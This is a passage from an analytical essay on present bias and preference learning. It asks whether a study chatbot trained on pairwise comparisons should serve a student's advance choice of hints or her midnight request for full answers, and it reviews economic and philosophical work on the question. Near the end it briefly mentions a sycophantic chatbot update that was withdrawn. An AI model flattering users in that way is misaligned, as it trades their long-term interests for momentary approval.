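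Response times could help to test this. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If *r* is the difference in value and *a* the threshold, then

$$\text{log-odds} = 2ar, \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a \tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

Researchers who record both choices and decision times can estimate *a* and *r* separately at each delay. In the calibration example, let *a* and *r* both be 1 at midnight. If present bias halves *r* on Sunday, decisions should take 21 percent longer, because the options seem closer in value. If students instead halve *a* because they are less careful, decisions should take 70 percent less time.

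The test can't rule out every kind of unequal noise. The model fixes the noise in the evidence at 1, which is only a choice of units. If the evidence about next week is twice as noisy and students respond by doubling their threshold, their choices and times are exactly the same as if *r* had halved.

Response times also include reading time, which the model has to subtract, and a student who has seen the pair before will read it faster. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares times only within groups, such as one annotator or one labelling session, because times depend on the person's speed and the difficulty of the task. A student's choices on Sunday afternoon and at midnight on Tuesday come from different sessions, and a tired student may be slower at everything. The response times in the *ResponseRank* experiments were also simulated.

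Another pair of replies might provide a simpler check. Suppose two hints are equally quick to use, but one prepares students for the exam better by *N* units. That benefit comes later on both occasions, so with equal noise the log-odds are β*N* both times. If the log-odds are half as large on Sunday, Sunday's choices are noisier, and developers can correct the calibration ratio for this. The check fails if the noise comes from mistakes about the benefits, because β then cancels out and both ratios would be 1.

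### Why choices are not enough on their own

All these calculations assume that the β–δ model is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They split a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A student who picks the hint on Sunday and the full answer at midnight could therefore be:

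- someone who prefers the hint overall but is present-biased;
- someone who wants hints on Sundays and answers at midnight, and gets exactly what she wants;
- someone who picks what she wants least every time.

More observations can't settle this, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the student would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the student's behaviour would not reliably identify her preferences. Given a program that reproduces her behaviour, one more line can define her reward as 1 for whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, empty explanations like this are nearly as short as the shortest possible one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. They argue less formally that a sensible explanation must be longer, because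 it has to specify the size of each bias.

People do infer each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The two-delay method makes such an assumption when it treats *S* and *D* as the same on Sunday and at midnight. This assumption, rather than the data, rules out a student who simply wants different things on different days.

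Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that, in nearly all environments of the kind they study, many reward functions produce the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but imply different best actions for an exponential discounter. This ambiguity remains even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how the person discounts. However, their proof lets rewards vary freely from one situation to another, and the two-delay method gets its extra information by assuming they can't.

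*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025; manuscript dated 2020) shows that for any β and δ, some set of benefits fits the observed choices. Researchers can usually recover both factors if they find situations that differ in their future benefits but not in their immediate ones. In practice, the data determine the product βδ much more precisely than either factor. The paper recommends building methods around preference reversals and demand for commitment instead. That recommendation favours asking people about the same options twice. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) proves that the way choices change as a deadline approaches can identify β, δ and the benefits for someone who correctly anticipates their own present bias, and estimates them well in simulations.

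### Learning the bias from data

If developers don't know which bias people have, they could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Assuming the wrong bias can lead to wrong inferences about what people want. In their example, a graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, works through the night and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting instead of overoptimism may conclude that he enjoys writing all night.

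Shah and colleagues simulated people with various biases moving around a grid of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. They trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned, using 7,000 examples in which the rewards were known. Then they used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 new cases. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards:

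| Simulated person | Network learns the bias | Network assumes random slips only | Exact planner assumes no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 91.1% | 74.4% | 96.1% |
| Sophisticated | 91.8% | 77.1% | 96.7% |
| Naive, with random slips | 98.5% | 77.3% | 47.7% |
| Sophisticated, with random slips | 98.8% | 74.5% | 48.0% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is small compared with the loss from using a neural network to approximate planning. For someone with no bias, exact planning recovered 98 percent of the reward and the learned network 87 percent. But their conclusion seems too pessimistic for present-biased people who also make random slips, because learning the bias did about twice as well for them as exact planning that ignored it.

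The task probably explains why ignoring the bias did so well for people who made no slips. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a person eventually reaches the best square, an observer who takes her behaviour at face value learns where that square is. A student who asks for the full answer every night gives an observer no similar evidence.

Learning the bias also required either examples with known rewards or the assumption that people are close to rational. The calibration pair in the two-delay method plays a similar role to the known rewards, because developers know in advance what kind of benefit separates its options. Both methods assume that people have the same bias across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

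### When an impulsive system keeps scrolling

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person browsing an online feed as two systems. The reflective system decides whether to open the feed. It gets an average benefit *v* from each item while it is interested, and each item costs *W* in time that the person could have spent elsewhere. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*. The impulsive system reacts only to the item just seen, and with probability *p* it carries on to the next one whether or not the reflective system wants to stop. The expected number of items and the net benefit of a visit are

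$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Let *v* = 4 and *W* = 1. If *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, people view six items on average, five of them while still interested, and gain 14 units. If *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, they still view six items on average, but only two while still interested, and gain 2 units. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell these feeds apart.

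If the company makes the second feed even harder to stop using, visits lengthen from six items to eight while the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the reflective system chooses not to open the feed, and use stops abruptly. Until then, every test that measured time spent would have looked like a success.

Other data can separate the two systems. If people report that they wanted two items and the records show six, the extra four imply that *p* is 0.8. A company can also check whether people are happier after longer visits, how many of them open the feed at all, and whether they leave when a reminder interrupts them. For a study chatbot, developers could check whether students keep turning on a mode that withholds answers, and how many messages they send once it is on.

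The model is purely theoretical, and it treats the reflective system's view as the person's real preference. But opening the feed and continuing to scroll are separate decisions, so the model suggests a source of evidence that pairwise comparisons lack. Developers who record only the scrolling, or only which reply a user picks at midnight, observe mainly one of the two systems.

### Collecting comparisons at two delays

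Most of this work consists of proofs and simulations, but it is enough to design a study with real comparisons:

1. Record when each person chose and when she would use the reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons estimate a score that depends partly on how developers sampled them, so a score without this record is hard to interpret.
2. Ask the same students to compare the same kinds of reply in advance and in the moment, using similar but new exercises. Give them the reply they chose, so that both choices count.
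3. Include some pairs that differ only in immediate payoff and others that differ only in later payoff.
4. Fit a reward that depends on the delay.

For the last step, give each reply *y* a short-term score *s*(*y*) and a long-term score *l*(*y*). With δ = 1, its reward is

$$r_{\text{now}}(y) = s(y) + \beta\, l(y), \qquad r_{\text{later}}(y) = \beta\,\big(s(y) + l(y)\big).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the difference between two replies' rewards at the same delay. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) is a partial precedent because it uses paired comparisons to fit rewards that adapt to context. Its method also lets people mark two options as equivalent, which could help check that calibration pairs match on the benefits they are meant to share.

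The main drawback is that paid raters can't supply the immediate choices, because they never use the replies. Developers would need students with real homework who are willing to answer questions at midnight, and those who drop out may be the ones under the most pressure. Mild present bias would also take many choices to detect. If β were 0.9 and *M* were 2, developers would need about 1,700 choices at each delay for the expected difference between the two delays to reach statistical significance.

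A student's circumstances may also change between Sunday and midnight. If she discovers on Tuesday that she has two more assignments, avoiding a thirty-second wait might become twice as valuable. The calibration ratio would then be 0.5 even if she had no present bias, and developers could not detect the problem from the pair that differs only in later payoff. They could partly address this by also asking at midnight about next week's exercises, much as Read and van Leeuwen varied hunger separately from delay. That would separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of delay, but it would not separate out the effect of an unexpectedly heavy workload.

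Differences between people cause another error. Suppose half of the students have a β of 1 and the other half have a β of 0.2. With *M* = 2, their pooled choices give an estimate of 0.52, although the average is 0.6. Estimating β for each student avoids this error but needs many choices from each. Danzer and Zeidler found little relation between present bias for food and for money, so students may also have a different β for waiting than for learning. The calibration pair would then measure the wrong bias for choices between the hint and the full answer.

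## Which choice should count as the person's preference

Suppose developers collect comparisons at two delays and the method works. They learn that the full answer is worth 6 units more to a student that night, that the hint is worth 10 units more later, and that her β is 0.5. They can now predict that she will choose the hint on Sunday and the full answer at midnight on Tuesday. They still can't determine from the data which of the two choices the chatbot should serve.

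### Counting the advance choice

Economists who study present bias usually side with Sunday. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, describe the pull of immediate gratification as something people disagree with at every other moment of their lives. Applied to the student, their argument runs as follows:

1. Looking ahead, she weighs Tuesday night and the exam evenly, and prefers the hint.
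2. At midnight she prefers the full answer only because she scales down everything that isn't immediate.
3. A weighting that she applies at one moment and rejects at all others is a mistake, and a mistake shouldn't count as her preference.

The argument doesn't always favour should options. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's own example, a person should buy a bag of crisps whenever the pleasure outweighs the price and the later harm to her health.

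Policy can change a good deal if economists accept this view. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, estimate that the best tax on cigarettes is at least a dollar a pack higher if smokers are time-inconsistent, because the tax should then also reflect the costs they impose on themselves. They cite as evidence of inconsistency that smokers underestimate how hard it is to quit and look for devices to help them. A smoker who looks for such help accepts the third premise herself, but a student who asks for a full answer may not accept it.

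Sadoff and colleagues call the habit of siding with advance choices "simply tradition", and the third premise is hard to defend by counting the moments at which a person holds each preference. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that the result depends on which moments are counted. On every date but one, the student prefers the hint for Tuesday. But if we count only the occasions when she is sitting in front of an exercise, she prefers the full answer more often.

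A more serious objection is that on Sunday she doesn't bear the effort she is signing up for. Bernheim and Rangel mention the possibility that people understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete. O'Donoghue and Rabin partly agree, warning that people project their current tastes onto the future, so someone who doesn't want crisps today underestimates how much she will want them next week. Such errors affect advance choices but not immediate ones. The long-run standard requires both an even weighting and a correct forecast, and choosing in advance provides only the even weighting. A Sunday choice based on a bad forecast can therefore be wrong even by that standard.

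People don't always end up wishing they had kept to the plan, either. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006) that people looking back on a recent choice between work and pleasure tended to regret choosing pleasure, while people looking back several years tended to regret choosing work. They attribute this to guilt fading faster than the feeling of having missed out. Memory is selective, and it's easy to wish you'd had more fun once the exam is over, so the later regret isn't obviously more accurate. But the finding does undermine the claim that people favor the plan at every moment except the moment of temptation.

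In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) concede that economists have not agreed on a standard, but they still expect long-run utility, calculated with β set to 1, to prove the best single one. One reason is that it often gives the same result as a stricter test, which counts a change as an improvement only if the person would welcome it from her standpoint at every date.

In the homework example, taking the hint tonight leaves the student 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 unit worse off, as she sees it at midnight. Taking the hint on a later night is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 units to her now. So if she has to choose between hints every night and full answers every night, she prefers hints even at midnight, as long as the rule covers at least one more night. She would rather have the answer tonight and hints from tomorrow, but if a developer offers only the two rules, she makes the same choice at midnight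 as on Sunday. This matters for training because a developer sets how a chatbot will behave on many nights, while a pairwise comparison covers only one.

### Counting only what both choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices should guide a planner simply because the person made them, whether or not they reveal some deeper aim. In their view, when two choices conflict, as the ones made on Sunday and at midnight do, neither overrules the other.

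Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choosing as a circumstance that affects what the student picks without changing what she gets, so her two choices conflict. They argue that if a hint chosen on Sunday and a hint chosen at midnight were different goods, a hint chosen for her by a planner would be a third good, and neither of her own choices would be evidence about it.

They define one option as unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. They prove that this ranking is never circular, however erratic the choices are, and that any ranking that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice. Suppose the chatbot could also give a full solution with a mistake in it, and the student rejects this on both occasions. The hint and the correct answer then both rank above the faulty solution. The definition doesn't rank the hint against the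 correct answer, which is the only comparison the developers were unsure about.

Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the gap by discarding choices in which a person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, developers could discard a midnight choice if the student wrongly believed that copying would teach her as much as working, or a Sunday choice if she had overlooked two other assignments. Bernheim and Rangel also discard choices that addicts make in the presence of drug cues, arguing that repeated use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards. Ordinary tiredness is a much weaker reason to discard a choice. If a student understands both replies and would rather go to bed, her choice should still count.

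They also find partial support for the long-run view. If planners consider only choices that settle a whole plan at once, the best plan is the one the person prefers on the first day, because nobody can choose her own past and so no later choice shows how she would rank complete plans. But once Tuesday arrives, other plans for the remaining days count as optimal too. The result therefore gives a student's plan at the start of term some authority over how to set up her chatbot, but it doesn't justify refusing her request at midnight.

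When a person's advance and in-the-moment choices conflict, developers could decide between them as Sadoff and colleagues did in the grocery study, by fitting a utility model only to the choices that agree. Suppose a student chooses between a hint and the full answer for ten exercises, once in advance and again on the night. She picks the hint both times for six exercises and the full answer both times for one, and she switches from the hint to the full answer for three. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the seven agreed choices gives log-odds of ln 6, or about 1.79, in favour of the hint, so it counts all three switches as losses.

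This assumes that the three disputed exercises are like the other seven. They probably aren't, since she may have switched on those three because they were the longest. A better model would include the benefits themselves, so that she should take the hint whenever *S* < *wD*, where *S* is the answer's short-term advantage, *D* is the hint's long-term advantage and *w* is the weight that later benefits deserve. If she makes no random slips, her choices agree on the hint when *S* < β*D* and on the answer when *S* > *D*. Every *w* between β and 1 fits all of these choices perfectly, but the model favors the full answer on every disputed exercise if *w* = β and the hint on every one if *w* = 1. Developers can't learn from the agreed choices which *w* is right, so any verdict on the disputed ones comes from the model's other assumptions and from which exercises happened to be in the sample.

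### Whether a consistent preference lies underneath

Both positions allow for a better-informed student whose choices would be consistent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that researchers can identify such a student. They argue that economists who correct people's choices for mistakes implicitly picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists explain the shell in detail but never explain how the agent inside arrives at complete and consistent preferences.

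To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They then suppose he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, and ask whether the cake's position would still influence him. He would know exactly how much pleasure the cake will give him and how much good the fruit will do. But he may have no formula for trading one against the other, and if so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination. Likewise, the student could know exactly how much sleep and how many exam marks are at stake and still find that nothing makes one choice correct.

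They also discuss the Amsterdam snack experiment. They think the time of day when people order isn't a good reason to want a different snack next week, but this doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar is the rational choice.

The argument is stronger for the cake's position on the counter than for temptation. Joe has no opinion about where the cake should stand, but many people have firm opinions about their own self-control. Even Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, and that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. The student falls in between. If she wrote herself a rule on Sunday and is annoyed on Wednesday that she broke it, developers can use her own judgement as evidence of what she prefers. If she doesn't mind having broken it, the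 sceptics are probably right about her.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. That answers the psychological complaint, but coherence alone won't help the developers much, because the student could become consistent by taking either the hint both times or the answer both times.

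### How it feels, and what she wants to want

Daniel Kahneman proposed measuring experience instead of choices. With Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, he argued in 1997 that the value of an outcome is the sum of how good or bad it feels from moment to moment. This differs from the long-run view when people forecast badly. If the student expects the hint to bring her 10 units of benefit later but she experiences only 4, the full answer was better for her, whatever she chose on Sunday.

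This is difficult to measure. Researchers mostly rely on self-reports, but Infante and colleagues point out that these also depend on context, because people judging their lives give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. A student who has just finished a hard proof will rate hints differently from one who has just been reminded of her exam. Some benefits of learning may also never be felt.

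Philosophers have offered another way to choose between conflicting desires, which draws on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 point that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that want, and many philosophers have taken the second desire as the one that represents her. On this view, the developers should find out which of the student's requests she stands by. Many students would stand by the request for a hint. But the student in Padiyath and colleagues' course who openly preferred points without understanding seems to have endorsed getting the full answer, so developers who follow Frankfurt should give it to that student.

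In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people trying to acquire a value they don't yet have, such as someone who takes a class hoping to learn to love music that now bores her. That person's present choices understate the value, and so does her present endorsement, because she only half grasps what she is working towards. A student who hopes to learn to enjoy proofs is in the same position, and hints may serve her even if she can't yet say why they are worth the trouble. But almost any restriction can be defended in this way, including one that reflects the developer's ambitions for her more than her own.

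### Recommending what people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment comparing a system built on what people wish they wanted with one built on what they do want. The researchers first showed 898 people posts linking to 52 news articles. For each article, people rated how much they actually wanted to read it, how much they would ideally want to, how likely they were to read it now, and how likely they were to save it for later. The researchers used the last two ratings for 42 of the articles to train models that predicted people's actual and ideal preferences for the other ten.

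In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts, and each received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. The researchers picked at random whether it would be the article the person was predicted to actually want most, the one she would ideally want most, or any of the ten. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Except in the first and last rows, the scale runs from 1 to 7:

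| | Tuned to actual preferences | Tuned to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

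People who received the ideal recommendation enjoyed their reading less but had a higher opinion of it. Clicks fell by nearly a quarter, which Khambatta and colleagues describe as modest but a company that depends on advertising would notice. The extra 35 cents a month is only what people said they would pay.

The experiment's design also favoured the ideal version. The researchers selected the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them were far apart, and their models were better at finding articles people would ideally want than articles they actually wanted. In the training data, switching from the actual to the ideal recommendation raised the ideal rating by 14.8 points out of 100 and lowered the actual rating by only 4.4. A company with years of browsing data could probably predict actual wants much more accurately, so its users would give up more enjoyment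 by switching to ideal recommendations.

People rated whether they were "better off" just after reading, and nobody checked whether their lives later improved, for example whether they saved any money. The ideal system tended to pick personal finance tips over a paternity scandal, and some people may have felt that the tips *ought* to have done them good. All the ratings also came from a single sitting, so the experiment compared two attitudes that people hold at the same time. That is closer to Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires than to the difference between choosing in advance and choosing in the moment.

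One result bears on Callard's view. Among people who had declined the recommended article but had to read it anyway, those given the ideal one were 0.27 points more willing to read similar articles in future. There was no such difference among people who had accepted the recommendation. This contrast was only just significant and the researchers hadn't predicted it, but it is what we would expect if some tastes develop only after people try things they wouldn't have picked.

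The experiment is now dated, since it used simple models to choose one article out of ten. *Human bias in algorithm design* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) has since proposed that platform designers move algorithms from wants towards shoulds by observing behaviour over longer periods. The 2026 chatbot studies by Padiyath and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues compared what people said they wanted from AI with what they did, but neither trained one system on stated wants and another on behaviour and let people use both. After withdrawing its sycophantic update in 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is consistent with Khambatta's result but doesn't test it.

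### What each view would have developers train on

For the student whose full answer is worth 6 that night and whose hint is worth 10 later, the positions lead to different training data:

| What counts | Reply it favours | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run preference | Hint | Advance choices by students who know their workload, or immediate choices corrected for β |
| Unambiguous choice | Neither for one night; hint as a rule for many nights | Only comparisons that come out the same on both occasions |
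| No hidden preference | Neither | Both kinds of choice, labelled by occasion, so that the chatbot can follow either |
| Experience | Whichever feels better in total | Reports of how students feel, from that night until after the exam |
| Endorsed desires | Whichever she stands by | Her later judgement of her own requests |
| Values she is acquiring | Hint, if she is trying to become good at proofs | Her stated aims, checked against her progress |

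More of these views favour the hint than the full answer, partly because the example assumes that the later benefit is larger and that she has forecast it correctly. If the exercise is busywork, the long-run view favours the full answer too. The choice of view matters most when the two benefits are close, or when nobody knows how large the later one is, as with many requests to a chatbot.

### Letting the student decide

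Khambatta and colleagues suggest giving users more control over what an algorithm optimizes for. A chatbot could ask the student which of her choices should count, but Bernheim and Rangel show that asking her doesn't settle which choice is her real preference. If she decides on Sunday that Sunday's choice should count, she has made another choice in advance. If the chatbot asks her at midnight, she decides under the same temptation as before. Asking her which of those decisions should count requires a further choice, which has the same problem, and so on without end.

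User control can still be a good policy, because a developer who can't tell which view is right has a reason not to impose one on everybody. Its effects depend heavily on the default. An optional lock may miss the students who most need it, as the grocery study suggested. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2005 paper describes a hypothetical design in which restriction is the default. Crisps are taxed, but people can avoid the tax by buying a licence in advance. If people know how much they will enjoy crisps, and the tax is high enough to deter anyone without a licence, a one-cent charge is enough to ensure that only those who think in advance that they should eat crisps will buy a licence. Someone who wrongly expects to resist crisps won't buy one, so the tax will deter her when she is tempted.

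A study chatbot could copy this by giving hints unless the student has asked beforehand for full answers on a particular night. A student who knows on Sunday that she will be overloaded on Tuesday can ask for them, but one who merely overestimates her willpower won't ask, so she will still get hints.

The restriction's weak point is overload she doesn't foresee. Suppose that on such nights the full answer is worth 16 to her instead of 6, while the hint is still worth 10 later. Without the restriction, she would always take the full answer. By the long-run standard, she gains 4 units from the restriction on an ordinary night and loses 6 on an overloaded one, so it helps on average as long as fewer than 40 percent of nights are overloaded. If one night in five is overloaded, she gains an average of 2 units a night. By the standard of her midnight choices, she loses 1 unit on an ordinary night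 and 11 on an overloaded one. An emergency override would let her avoid the larger loss, but she could also use it on any ordinary night when she was tired.
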